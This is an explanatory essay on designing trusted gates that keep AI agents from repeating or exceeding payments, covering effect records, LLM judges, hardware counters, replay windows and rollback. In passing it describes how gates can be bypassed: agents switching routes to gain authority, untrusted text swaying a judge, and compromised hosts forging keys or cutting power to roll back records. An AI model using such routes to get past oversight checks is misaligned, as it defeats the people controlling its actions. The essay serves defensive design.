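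Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to behaviour in general. If some programs have a certain behaviour, such as paying invoice 17, and others lack it, no algorithm can always tell which are which.

The theorem still allows useful checkers. A checker can answer correctly for many programs and return "don't know" for the rest, or it can accept only programs written in a limited language. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *EquiBench*, a benchmark in which language models compare programs, that existing methods focus on particular domains such as SQL queries.

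The gate can also let the script run until it tries to contact the bank, then check that message. The payee and amount are fixed by then, so the gate doesn't have to predict what the script will do. This works only if the script can't reach the bank without going through the gate.

### One effect record for every route

In Zhu and Wang's design, ClosureBound, a trusted adapter at each sink converts the request into the standard effect record described earlier, and the permission check doesn't use the name of the route. A call to the bank's interface and a completed web form may differ in fields and timing, but both become the same kind of payment record.

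If an adapter can't determine an action's effect, the gate refuses the action. Zhu and Wang give the example of a shell command whose payee and amount the adapter can't determine before it runs. The gate must either deny the command or confine it to a sandbox. If it uses a sandbox, the permission has to cover the worst the sandbox could allow, such as writing any file in one directory and contacting a fixed set of websites. Such a broad estimate is safe but blocks some legitimate commands.

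The state can also change between the check and the payment. ClosureBound therefore converts the request twice, once when the agent prepares the action and again just before the effect. The second result must match the first. If the web page has changed the payee, the hashes differ and the payment stops.

ClosureBound's guarantee about different routes is called path invariance. If two supported routes lead to equivalent effects under the same permission and in the same state, the gate applies the same limits to both, so an agent can't gain authority by switching from the interface to the browser. The proof depends on several assumptions:

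- Every route to a protected sink passes through an adapter.
- Each adapter describes the effect correctly.
- Equivalent effects lead the gate to the same set of rules.

Zhu and Wang state that they do not establish program equivalence. People decide which adapters belong together when they register them, and the theorem shows that the gate treats those adapters alike. If someone registers a faulty browser adapter, the proof offers no protection.

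Their tests support the logic of the gate. The full design gave the expected answer in all 40 of the test cases mentioned earlier, which consist of 32 unsafe actions and 8 harmless ones. Four of the unsafe actions reach a forbidden effect through a helper program, a shell or a browser. Zhu and Wang also had software explore every state of a small model of the system, and it found no violations of the declared safety rules across 84,608 states and 530,752 transitions. When they altered the model so that one shell route could skip the conversion, the software found a violation.

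The model contains only two routes. Neither test involved reading a real bank's web page, where an adapter is most likely to go wrong. Zhu and Wang have kept the implementation private, so other people can't rerun the tests.

Path invariance also doesn't stop a second payment, because a fresh approval for invoice 17 would allow it by either route. The gate still needs a separate key, made from only some of the record's fields, to catch the repeat.

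The invoice number may be missing, because the bank's form may not ask for one. The gate should then hold the payment until the agent or a person supplies it.

### Declared effects and footprints

Designers can also describe in advance what effects each tool has. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop for training and testing small language models. Every tool has a declaration of whether it computes, reads, writes or does something irreversible, and whether it is idempotent. A tool can be both irreversible and idempotent. For example, cancelling an order can't be undone, but cancelling it twice has the same effect as cancelling it once.

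The declaration also includes a footprint, which lists the resources the tool reads and writes. For example, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, and the actual identifier replaces `{event_id}` when the agent calls the tool. If a value is still unknown, the footprint uses a wildcard, as in `event:*`, which stands for every event.

For payments, `pay_invoice` would write to `invoice:inv-17`, and so would a browser adapter that had identified the invoice. If two actions write to different resources, neither can repeat the other, so the gate can rule out a payment of invoice 18 as a repeat without further checks. Actions that write to the same resource may still differ. For example, paying invoice 17 and changing its due date both write to `invoice:inv-17`. A script whose invoice number is unknown writes to `invoice:*`, which overlaps with every past payment, so the gate would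 have to examine all of them.

Footprints work only if the tools name resources consistently. A bank transfer tool might declare that it writes to `account:supplier-a`, while an invoice payment tool declares `invoice:inv-17`. The gate would find no overlap and wrongly treat the two payments as unrelated. Both tools should list the account, but then the payments for invoices 17 and 18 overlap as well, and the gate needs a finer comparison to separate them.

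In EffectWorld, some calls to different tools are also equivalent. The `complete_tasks` tool can finish several tasks in one call, and its declaration can name the tool that finishes a single task. A program that shortens wasteful plans uses this link to replace five calls with one. On the main test set, the wasteful plans averaged 4.52 calls per task and the best plans 2.11. The program cut every wasteful plan to the same number of calls as the best plan.

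That shows how much accurate declarations can do. But Kovalenko and Redchych wrote both the tools and the declarations, while a company has to get many of its tools from other companies. If a payment tool also emails the supplier and its declaration leaves out the email, the gate will not detect that a second call sends a second email. Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 registered tools, which Kovalenko and Redchych cite, found that labels such as "read-only" and "idempotent" are common but too coarse to show what a call does to the outside world.

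Showing the declarations to the agent also isn't enough. Small models trained in EffectWorld's office learned to ask before irreversible actions, but they did so much less often with the shop's unfamiliar tools. Putting the declarations into the tool descriptions helped only a little. A gate can apply the declarations to every call, whatever the model has learned.

### Running both actions on a copy

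The gate can also test whether two actions have the same effect by running each on its own copy of the system and comparing the results. In EffectWorld, the shortening program accepts a shorter plan only if a replay ends in the same state and causes no new errors.

The comparison has to ignore details that change every time, such as receipt numbers and the exact time of payment. Deciding which details to ignore is again the choice of Ω. If the designer ignores too few, no two payments ever match, but if the designer also ignores the payment reference, the payments for invoices 17 and 18 may match.

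The test result also depends on the starting state. Adding $500 and setting the balance to $500 give the same result on a copy with an empty account, but if the account starts with $200, the balances are $700 and $500. Tests can show that two actions differ, but no number of matching results can prove that they always have the same effect.

A copy made after the first payment can mislead in another way. If the accounting system rejects payments for invoices marked as settled, and the company has already paid invoices 16 and 17, a request to pay either one changes nothing on the copy. The two results match, so the gate might treat different payments as the same. The gate should compare both actions from a state before either payment, as EffectWorld does by replaying each plan on a fresh state.

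EffectWorld can copy everything because its whole world is simulated. A company can copy its own database, but not the bank's database or the supplier who reads an email. The copy must also have no connection to the real bank, or the test could pay supplier A. Some services offer a test mode, but its records may not match the live ones.

So a copy is most useful for finding out what an obscure script would do. The gate runs the script against a stand-in for the bank, records the attempted payment and turns it into an effect record for the ordinary lookup. The gate must still check the message later sent to the real bank, because the script may try to pay a different invoice on that run.

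### Solver proofs for restricted languages

For some languages, a program called a solver can compare two commands across all starting states at once. It translates the commands into logical formulas and searches for a state in which their results differ. If it proves that no such state exists, the commands are equivalent. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. It may also run out of time without an answer.

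SQL, the usual language for databases, shows both the value of such a proof and how easily a person can get the answer wrong. These commands both appear to mark invoice 17 as paid:

```
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 17;

UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid'
WHERE id = 17 AND status <> 'paid';
```

Suppose one SQL command sets the status of invoice 17 to "paid", and a second does the same only if the invoice isn't already paid. The two commands have different effects only if the status is empty. SQL treats a comparison with an empty value as unknown, so the first command changes the status to "paid" and the second leaves it empty. A solver would find this case. If the database doesn't allow empty statuses, the same solver could prove that the commands always leave the table in the same state.

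That proof would cover only the table. Suppose the database emails the supplier whenever a command updates an invoice. If invoice 17 is already paid, the first command still updates the row and triggers another email, while the second matches no row. Unless the proof also covers the email, the gate will wrongly treat the commands as interchangeable.

Solvers also work on short machine-code programs. Li and colleagues built part of EquiBench with a superoptimizer, a tool that searches for a faster program with the same result. It tests candidates to discard wrong ones, then confirms the rest with a formal proof. In one pair, a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number is equivalent to a single processor instruction. The programs are 8 to 29 lines long, and the proof covers only the values they return.

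Such tools don't extend easily to whole payment scripts. A script may call a software library, contact a bank and react to the reply, and the solver would need an accurate description of each of these. The SQL research that Li and colleagues cite concerns queries, which only read data, but a single-use rule governs changes. A company could start by using these tools on a small set of database updates and send everything else to another check.

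### Asking a language model to compare actions

A language model, usually called a judge in this role, can compare almost any two actions, including a script and a sequence of clicks. It needs no adapter or declaration, but it can return a confident wrong answer.

EquiBench gives some idea of how often this happens with code. It contains 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. Of the 17 models Li and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall, judging 78.0% of the pairs correctly. When only variable names changed, the best score was 91.2%. In the two hardest categories, the best scores were 62.3% and 68.8%. Showing the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step barely helped.

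All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better. Many of the programs were far longer than a payment script, with an average of 541 lines in one category. But the models tended to label equivalent programs as different when their structure differed greatly. A second payment through the browser looks very different from a call to `pay_invoice`, so a judge with the same tendency would miss the repeats that the company added it to catch. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), which introduces another benchmark for comparing code, also finds models unreliable when simple changes alter a program's appearance.

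There is less evidence on tool calls. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare the actions of agents that had started from the same situation. The model labelled each pair as equivalent, contradictory or unclear. They were measuring how consistently agents behave, not detecting repeats.

| Pair of tool calls | Share labelled equivalent |
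|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 97.6% |
| Same tool, different arguments | 6.1% |
| Different tools (695 pairs) | 0% |

The first row is slightly worrying, because a simple comparison of fields would match all of those pairs. The 6.1% isn't an error rate, since different arguments can mean the same thing, as with "New York" and "NYC". The last row doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 can recognise the same effect from different tools. It matched none of the 695 pairs, which is correct if none shared an effect, but otherwise means it missed every pair that did. A test for a gate would need many pairs known to share an effect, such as two payments of the same invoice, one made through an interface and the other through a browser.

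Abichandani and colleagues also checked 30 labels by hand and agreed with 29 of them (96.7%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 83%.

A judge's instructions can rule out equivalence between calls to different tools, whatever their effects. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for judging whether two tool calls are equivalent. One of its criteria is that both calls use the same tool name. That makes sense for grading an agent's answer against a reference answer, but a gate that reused the prompt would never match a browser action to a `pay_invoice` call.

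Rules of thumb can replace the judge, though they bring back the problem of similarity. *AgentLens* (2026) matches the actions of different coding agents so that it can evaluate how they worked. It treats two terminal commands as equivalent if they belong to the same group, such as search commands, and share more than half of their distinct words. Suppose a gate applied that threshold to these payment commands:

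```
pay --to supplier-a --amount 500 --invoice 17
pay --to supplier-a --amount 500 --invoice 18
```

The commands share six of their eight distinct words, or 75%, so the gate would refuse to pay invoice 18. Like any cut-off on similarity, the rule isn't transitive. *AgentLens* can pass unclear cases to a language model, but its developers switched this option off in their experiments to keep the results reproducible. A company that has to explain why it blocked a payment has the same reason to be careful about using a language model to judge equivalence.

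The judge also reads text that the agent or an outsider may have written, such as a payment memo or a web page. That text could sway the judge's verdict, but it doesn't affect an exact comparison of keys.

### What it costs to compare every pair

An adapter that produces a key needs only one lookup, however many actions the gate has recorded. A judge has to compare the new action with old ones one at a time, and each comparison could produce a false match.

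Suppose the gate has 1,000 stored actions, and the judge wrongly matches a new action with an unrelated old one 0.1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a new action matches nothing wrongly is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. So about 63% of new actions would match something by mistake. In general, with n stored actions and a false-match rate of p, the chance of at least one false match is

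1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The gate can reduce n by first discarding actions that have a different type or involve a different resource. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 actions are payments, and 10 of those went to supplier A.

| What the judge compares with the new payment | Comparisons | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Every stored action | 1,000 | 63.2% |
| Payments only | 200 | 18.1% |
| Payments to supplier A | 10 | 1.0% |

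The last figure is probably too low, because the remaining comparisons are the hardest. A judge will rarely confuse an invoice payment with a calendar entry, but it may well confuse two $500 payments to supplier A. If the false-match rate among these harder comparisons is 2%, ten of them give an 18% chance of a false match. Narrowing still helps, but much of the remaining error comes from actions that look alike.

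Narrowing can also make the gate miss a real repeat. If the gate has classified a browser payment as "web browsing", it will never compare it with a new call to `pay_invoice`. The type and resource should therefore come from a trusted adapter or declaration, and an action with an unknown type should stay in every comparison. A few such actions do little harm, but if most scripts and browser sessions have unknown types, the gate ends up comparing nearly everything.

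The company could look for a more accurate judge instead. To keep the chance of any false match in 1,000 comparisons below 1%, its false-match rate per pair would have to be about 0.001%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 labelled pairs of different actions without an error, far more than any test described here used.

More comparisons don't make the judge better at finding the real repeat. The new payment of invoice 17 may have only one true match on record. If the judge misses 20% of such pairs, the gate misses about 20% of those repeats, whether it makes 10 comparisons or 1,000.

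### Whether a judge may release an action

One proposal is to let a judge block an action or refer it to a person, but never to release an action only because the judge called it different from everything on record. The gate would combine the judge with an exact key like this:

| Key lookup | Judge's verdict | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Any | Handles the request as a retry or a repeat |
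| No match | Different | Releases the action |
| No match | Same | Asks a person, showing the earlier action |
| No reliable key | Different | Asks a person |
| No reliable key | Same | Refuses, or asks a person |

Without the judge, the gate would have released the action in the second row. The judge can only add holds to those the keys already impose, so a bad judge can't cause a double payment that the keys alone would have prevented. This suits a gate for which missed repeats are the more harmful error, especially since EquiBench suggests that judges tend to answer "different" when two actions look dissimilar.

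The main objection is the loss of availability, meaning people and agents can't get legitimate work done on time. If the company pays 200 invoices a week and the judge compares each with 1,000 stored actions, the figures above give about 126 false alarms a week. Someone who sees that many will probably start approving them without reading them, and then the referrals protect very little. Ten comparisons per payment at the same 0.1% error rate would produce about two false alarms a week, few enough for a person to take seriously.

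The proposal is harder to defend for actions without a reliable key, because it sends every one of them to a person. Suppose agents make 1,000 script payments of $500, 10 of them are repeats, and the judge recognises seven of the repeats. If a verdict of "different" could release a payment, the company would pay three invoices twice and lose $1,500, assuming it never got the money back. To prevent this, a person has to check about 990 payments, which takes about 50 hours at three minutes each. The strict rule therefore costs more than it saves if staff time costs over $30 an hour.

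With payments of $5,000, the same 50 hours would save $15,000. The errors may also cluster. If an agent is stuck in a loop and the judge misreads its second payment, the judge will probably misread the third and fourth too. A company that lets the judge release small payments should therefore also cap their total.

The rule can also be looser where mistakes are easy to fix, and EffectWorld's distinction between ordinary writes and irreversible actions helps identify those cases. If a judge wrongly decides that a calendar entry is new, someone can delete the duplicate, so making a person approve every entry would waste time. The strict rule should still apply to irreversible actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

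For agents that write software, even that may be too much, since they can run hundreds of commands a day, few of which have keys. A sandbox helps too, since only commands that affect something outside it would need approval. For supplier payments, the easiest way to reduce the 50 hours of checking is usually to move the script payments to `pay_invoice`, where comparing exact keys is enough for almost all of them.

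## What a hardware gate can compute and remember

Exact keys prevent double payments only while the record of past keys is intact. If the record is a database on an ordinary server, anyone who controls the server can delete the entry for invoice 17 or restore a backup from before the payment. That could be a careless administrator, an intruder, or an agent with a shell on the same machine. A company can guard against this by building the gate as a separate device with its own processor, memory and cryptographic keys. The computer that runs the agent (the host) can then send requests to the gate but can't edit its record.

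Signing the record doesn't prevent rollback attacks, in which someone who controls the storage returns an old copy of the data. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes these attacks. The old copy has a valid signature but may still show invoice 17 as unpaid. The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. The gate writes the counter's value into each version of the record and rejects any version whose number doesn't match the counter.

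This protection has drawbacks. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a paper on security hardware for checking how companies train AI models, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that small, simple security modules tend to have fewer hidden flaws. A designer therefore has reason to limit a gate's memory and software. Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is slow to write and wears out with frequent writing.

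### Computing the key from the request that leaves

If the host supplies the key with each payment, a faulty or compromised host could resend the payment for invoice 17 with the key for invoice 18. The lookup would find no match, and the gate would pay invoice 17 again, even though its hardware and record were sound. O'Gara and colleagues make the general point that a security module's output is unreliable if its input is corrupt.

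The gate therefore has to compute the key itself, from the same bytes that it releases:

1. The gate copies the request into its own memory, so that the host can't change it during the check.
2. It reads the fields and refuses any request that doesn't fit the expected format.
3. It computes the key from the supplier, invoice and instalment, and looks it up.
4. If the key is new, the gate records it, adds an idempotency key to the request and signs the result.

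The bank must reject payments without the gate's signature, or the host could bypass the gate. The signature also prevents the host from changing the invoice number after the gate signs. But the host can still send the signed request twice, and both copies will have a valid signature. Only the bank can stop the second one, by honouring the idempotency key in the request.

A small chip can easily compute a hash and a signature. Handling every alias, date format and currency is harder, and the adapters for scripts and web pages are too complex for the chip. Ordinary software on the host can do that work and give the gate a request in one fixed layout. If the software makes a mistake, the company may pay the wrong invoice, but the gate's record will match what the gate sent.

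The invoice register will probably stay outside the gate too. Whoever maintains the register should sign each entry, and the gate should check that signature, so that the host can't add invoice 17 again under a new identifier.

### Two checks in the Das draft

Das proposes a design in which the last check works this way. The September 2026 version is an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not endorsed. In this design, a protected component, such as a secure chip, first checks an action against policy. It then issues a single-use authority containing a digest of the action's details, such as the tool, arguments and destination.

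A second checkpoint sits at the last point before the action takes effect, for example in the tool dispatcher or at the payment service. It recomputes the digest from the action about to run and compares it with the one in the authority. It also checks that the authority is current, unused and meant for this checkpoint. If all these checks pass, it uses up the authority and lets the action through in one indivisible step. Whoever presents the authority must also prove possession of a separate key, so a stolen copy isn't enough.

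The second check catches changes made after approval, such as a refund changed from $50 to $5,000. But the authority has the same weakness as other single-use tokens, since a new request to pay invoice 17 can receive a new authority. The two digests wouldn't match, because Das's description of an action includes a nonce and a creation time. The draft mentions duplicate detection for payments but doesn't define a duplicate, so a company would have to add its own repeat key.

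Das has published reference code in Python, which passes all 58 of its tests. In one test, exactly one of 100 competing attempts to use the same authority succeeded. In others, changing the tool, the arguments or the destination after approval led to a refusal. The whole sequence took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, without any network traffic or real payment. But Das acknowledges that the code has no hardware protection. Both checkpoints are ordinary Python objects, and the program takes the result of the hardware's integrity check as an input. The tests show that the sequence of checks works in software, but they don't cover the hardware enforcement in the draft's title.

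### Five ways to remember past actions

After computing a key, the gate needs a way to tell whether the action is new. The table assumes that the keys are correct.

| Record | Memory | Repeats it misses | New actions it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of 32-byte keys | 32 MB for a million actions | None | Practically none |
| Bloom filter | 3.6 MB for a million actions | None | One in a million when full |
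| Counter | 8 bytes per slot | The same action under a new number | A lower number that arrives late |
| Sliding window | About 16 bytes per sender | The same action under a new number | A number too far behind the highest |
| Slot table | A number and a stored reply per slot | The same action under a new number | A new request that reuses a number |

#### Full lists and Bloom filters

A full list is the simplest choice, but a million keys take 32 MB, which is more than a small security chip usually has. Whether that matters depends on how many actions the gate handles. A company that pays 200 invoices a week adds about 333 KB of keys a year and would need 96 years to reach a million. A gate that handles ten actions a second would reach a million in 28 hours.

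The gate can save space by storing only part of each key. At 5 bytes per key, a million keys take 5 MB, and a new action has about a one in a million chance of matching an old one by accident. In a repeat check, a false match only blocks an action, but keys this short would be unsafe for approvals, because someone could search for a harmful action whose short key matches an approved one.

A Bloom filter is smaller still. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record a key, the gate uses several hash functions to choose positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To check a key, it looks at the same positions. If any bit is 0, the gate has never recorded the key. If all are 1, it probably has, but other keys may have set those bits. The filter therefore makes false repeats but no missed repeats. For n keys and an error rate p, the number of bits needed is

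m = n · ln(1/p) / (ln 2)²

With a million keys and an error rate of one in a million, this comes to 28.8 bits per key, or 3.6 MB in total, with 20 positions for each key.

That error rate applies when the filter is full. If the gate starts with an empty filter, the chance that it wrongly refuses any of the first million different actions is about 6%. After two million keys, it would wrongly refuse about one new action in 300, so the gate has to start another filter when the first is full.

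The Bloom filter also stores no details about a payment, so it can't mark one as pending, return a receipt, or reopen an entry when the bank sends the money back. Clearing the bits for one key could also clear bits that other keys share, which would make the filter miss repeats of those payments. A list that stores a 5-byte key and a 1-byte status for each payment takes 6 MB and avoids most of these problems, so the Bloom filter is hard to justify for payments.

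#### Counters and sliding windows

A counter is much smaller because one number stands for everything that came before. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using one for licences that let an AI chip operate. Each licence includes the number of licences that came before it, and the chip compares that number with its counter to detect reused or out-of-order licences.

A gate could number its approvals for supplier A in the same way. After approval 6, a strict gate accepts only approval 7, so if approval 7 is lost, the gate accepts nothing further. A lenient gate accepts approval 8 without having received 7, but must then refuse 7 if it arrives later. The number also doesn't identify what was approved, so if the manager approves invoice 17 as number 6 and again as number 7, the gate pays it twice.

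Counters suit supersession rules better, since those rules already need a version number for each slot. But 8 bytes per slot are enough only if every slot has a fixed place in memory. If the gate must look up the slot by a 32-byte key, each entry takes 40 bytes, which is more than an entry in the full list.

A sliding window allows some messages to arrive out of order. IPsec, a set of standards for protecting internet traffic, uses one to reject copied packets. Under the IETF's *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (2005), the sender numbers its packets from 1. The receiver records the highest valid number so far and which numbers in a window of recent ones have arrived. It accepts a higher number, rejects a number inside the window if it has already arrived, and rejects anything older than the window. It moves the window only after verifying the packet, so a forged packet with a huge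 number can't push genuine ones out.

The IETF's *IPsec Anti-Replay Algorithm without Bit Shifting* defines the window as the range from WB to WT, where WB = WT − W + 1 and W is the window's size. Suppose W is 64, the recommended default, and the manager takes a day to check a detail of approval 100, which is for invoice 17. If approvals 101 to 164 go through in the meantime, the window runs from 101 to 164, and the gate refuses approval 100 as too old, although nobody has used it. A payment gate therefore needs a window large enough to cover any normal delay. A window of 10,000 approvals needs only 1,250 bytes for its list.

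#### Slot tables

Version 4.1 of NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network, can also return an earlier result. *Network File System (NFS) Version 4 Minor Version 1 Protocol*, the standard edited by Noveck and Lever (2020), requires each request to carry a slot number and a sequence number. These slots are numbered places for requests, unlike the slots in a supersession rule. For each slot, the server keeps the last sequence number and the reply it sent. If the next request's sequence number is one higher, the server treats the request as new, and if the number is the same, it treats the request as a retry and returns the stored reply.

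The record stays the same size however many requests arrive. With 16 slots and replies of 1,000 bytes, it takes about 16 KB. However, requests within each slot must follow a strict order. *Sequence ID calibration for mis-ordered requests* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a client whose request arrives out of order often has to abandon the session and set up another.

The scheme also goes wrong if a client reuses a number for a different request, which the standard calls a false retry. Under the wording quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2020), a server may report a false retry it detects but doesn't always have to. The server must report it if the two requests come from different users, according to the text in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2010). *nfsd4*, a change to the Linux file server, catches only a few easy cases because catching them all is difficult.

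A gate can't detect every false retry, where a new request reuses an old request's number. In *NFSv4.1* (2018), Myklebust fixed a Linux client that caused false retries when someone interrupted a request. He explains that even a server with a perfect copy of the old arguments can't determine whether the client meant to repeat the call or make a new one. Likewise, if the host gives two identical $500 deposits the same number, the gate can't determine whether the second is a retry or a new deposit. The gate should therefore assign the numbers itself, one for each approved payment, and store a hash of each request to detect when a number is reused with different contents.

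### Storing the list outside the gate

The gate can leave the list on the host's disk and keep only a short digest of it. REBOUND, the system by Burke and colleagues, combines the hashes of all stored items in a tree. The single hash at the top, called the root, changes if any item changes. The hardware seals the root together with the current counter value. Whenever the host supplies an item, it must also supply the hashes that connect the item to the root.

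Before releasing a payment, the gate needs proof that the payment's key is not in the list. If the designer keeps the list sorted, the host can show the two neighbouring keys that the new key would fall between. With a million keys, each neighbour needs about 20 hashes, so the proof takes roughly 1.3 KB. An intruder could still delete the list, but the gate would then release no payments.

This moves the difficulty from how much the gate must store to how often it must write, because every payment changes the root and needs a new counter value. Suppose a location in flash memory survives 100,000 writes and each payment takes two. At 200 payments a week, the location would last almost five years, but at one payment a second it would last only 14 hours. Spreading the writes over many locations makes the memory last longer.

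O'Gara and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce writes. A chip can count in fast memory and use the charge in a capacitor to save the value when the power fails. It can also round the counter up at each start. For example, it might save 1,000 in advance, count towards it in fast memory, and resume from 1,000 after a crash. Rounding up skips some numbers but never reuses one, so it works for version numbers and nonces. It doesn't protect a list of payments, because skipping ahead can't recover a key that existed only in fast memory. For rare events, the chip can permanently burn one fuse per event.

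According to Burke and colleagues, most recent processors with protected memory, including those with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, have no built-in counter, so they need a separate security chip or a counter service. In their tests on software releases, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds. A delay like that hardly matters for a payment that waits for a manager's approval, but it would burden an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

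### When the gate may forget

To enforce a rule that an action must never happen again, the gate must keep a record of the action for as long as anyone could request it. The gate can safely delete the record only if it would refuse the action for some other reason.

The gate can delete an approval token's nonce after the token expires, provided nobody can turn back the gate's clock. If the token for invoice 17 expires on Friday, the gate can delete its nonce on Saturday. O'Gara and colleagues warn that people may try to slow a chip's clock by changing the chip's temperature or interfering with its power supply.

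New cryptographic keys can do the same job. IPsec keeps its record of packet numbers only for the life of one security association, a one-way connection with its own keys. Before the numbers run out, the sender sets up a new association, and the receiver starts again from zero because old packets fail under the new keys. If people install the keys by hand, the IETF standard advises against replay protection. Anyone who offers it anyway must preserve the sender's counter through restarts until someone replaces the key.

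Neither method is enough for a rule about the payment itself, because a manager could approve invoice 17 again after the gate has deleted its entry. To delete the entry safely, the gate needs a rule that also blocks new approvals. For example, at the end of 2027 it could delete its entries for 2026 and from then on refuse any invoice dated 2026 or earlier, taking the date from the signed register. Genuine invoices that arrive very late would go to a person.

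The gate can also delete the details and keep a marker. When REBOUND removes an old version of data, it keeps a "tombstone", an entry showing that the version is no longer eligible for use. For invoice 17, the 32-byte key would be enough of a marker. At 333 KB a year, 30 years of keys take 10 MB, so this company can probably keep every key.

### Power failures

A crash between recording a payment and releasing it leaves the outcome unclear. Das acknowledges this gap in the reference code and recommends idempotency keys or transactions for real systems. To recover, a hardware gate must save, besides the action key, the idempotency key and enough of the request to resend it unchanged, at least while the payment is in the Prepared state.

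Someone with access to the power supply can also choose when to cut it. Suppose the counter stands at 50. The gate prepares record 51, which lists invoice 17, but loses power before it advances the counter or sends the payment. It restarts from record 50, pays invoice 18 and seals that payment in another record 51. The host now has two valid records with the same number. At the next restart, the host can supply the first record 51, which doesn't list invoice 18, and the gate will pay that invoice again.

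Burke and colleagues prevent this with a method from an earlier system called Ariadne. After any crash, REBOUND raises the counter by two. In the example, the counter goes from 50 to 52, so the unfinished record 51 can never become valid.

If the host can't supply any valid record after a crash, the gate should stop until someone has compared its payments with the bank's list. Burke and colleagues leave the choice of recovery policy to future work.

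### Replacing or upgrading the gate

When a gate breaks, its replacement starts with an empty record and a counter at zero. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes TALOS, which moves a protected program from one machine to another and adds the old counter values to the new machine's counters. If the old counter stood at 5,000, the new machine's first increment gives 5,001. If the values don't load correctly, the program stops.

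If the old gate still works after the record moves to a new one, each gate could pay invoice 17 once. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes Keyfort, a system for small connected devices, and points out that tracking versions doesn't stop two copies of the same version from running at once. The old gate should therefore sign a statement that it has retired before the new one starts. If the old gate has failed and can't sign, the bank should cancel its signing key before accepting the new gate's. The new gate should also hold every invoice approved before the failure until someone has checked whether the bank paid it, because the latest backup may be out of date.

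Keyfort also prevents anyone from reinstalling old versions of a program that have known flaws. This also keeps a payment gate from running old software that can't find payments recorded under a newer key.

Still, a company sometimes has to go back to earlier software when an update fails. REBOUND permits this by treating an authorised rollback as a new step, giving the old content a new counter value and a log entry. The company could roll back the gate's rules this way, after checking that the old software can still find the recent keys, but it shouldn't roll back the record of payments.

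### Several gates

Two gates with separate records can each pay invoice 17 once, even if both work correctly. The packet standard offers no ready-made solution, because the IETF defines no replay protection for an association with several senders. Das's reference code doesn't share its record between machines either.

The gates can use one shared record, but then every payment depends on the network. The company can instead have one gate handle even keys and the other odd keys, with each refusing any key that isn't its own. The gates then don't need to communicate, but if one fails, its half of the invoices has to wait.

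If the company adds a third gate and reassigns keys by their remainder after division by three, two-thirds of the keys move to a different gate. Each old gate must stop accepting those keys before it hands over their records, or both gates could pay the same invoice in the meantime.

Dividing the keys doesn't work for a total that covers many invoices, such as supplier A's monthly ceiling of $5,000. The company can instead split the total, as CapLease does when an agent delegates, and give each of two gates $2,500 to spend. One gate may then refuse a payment while the other still has money.
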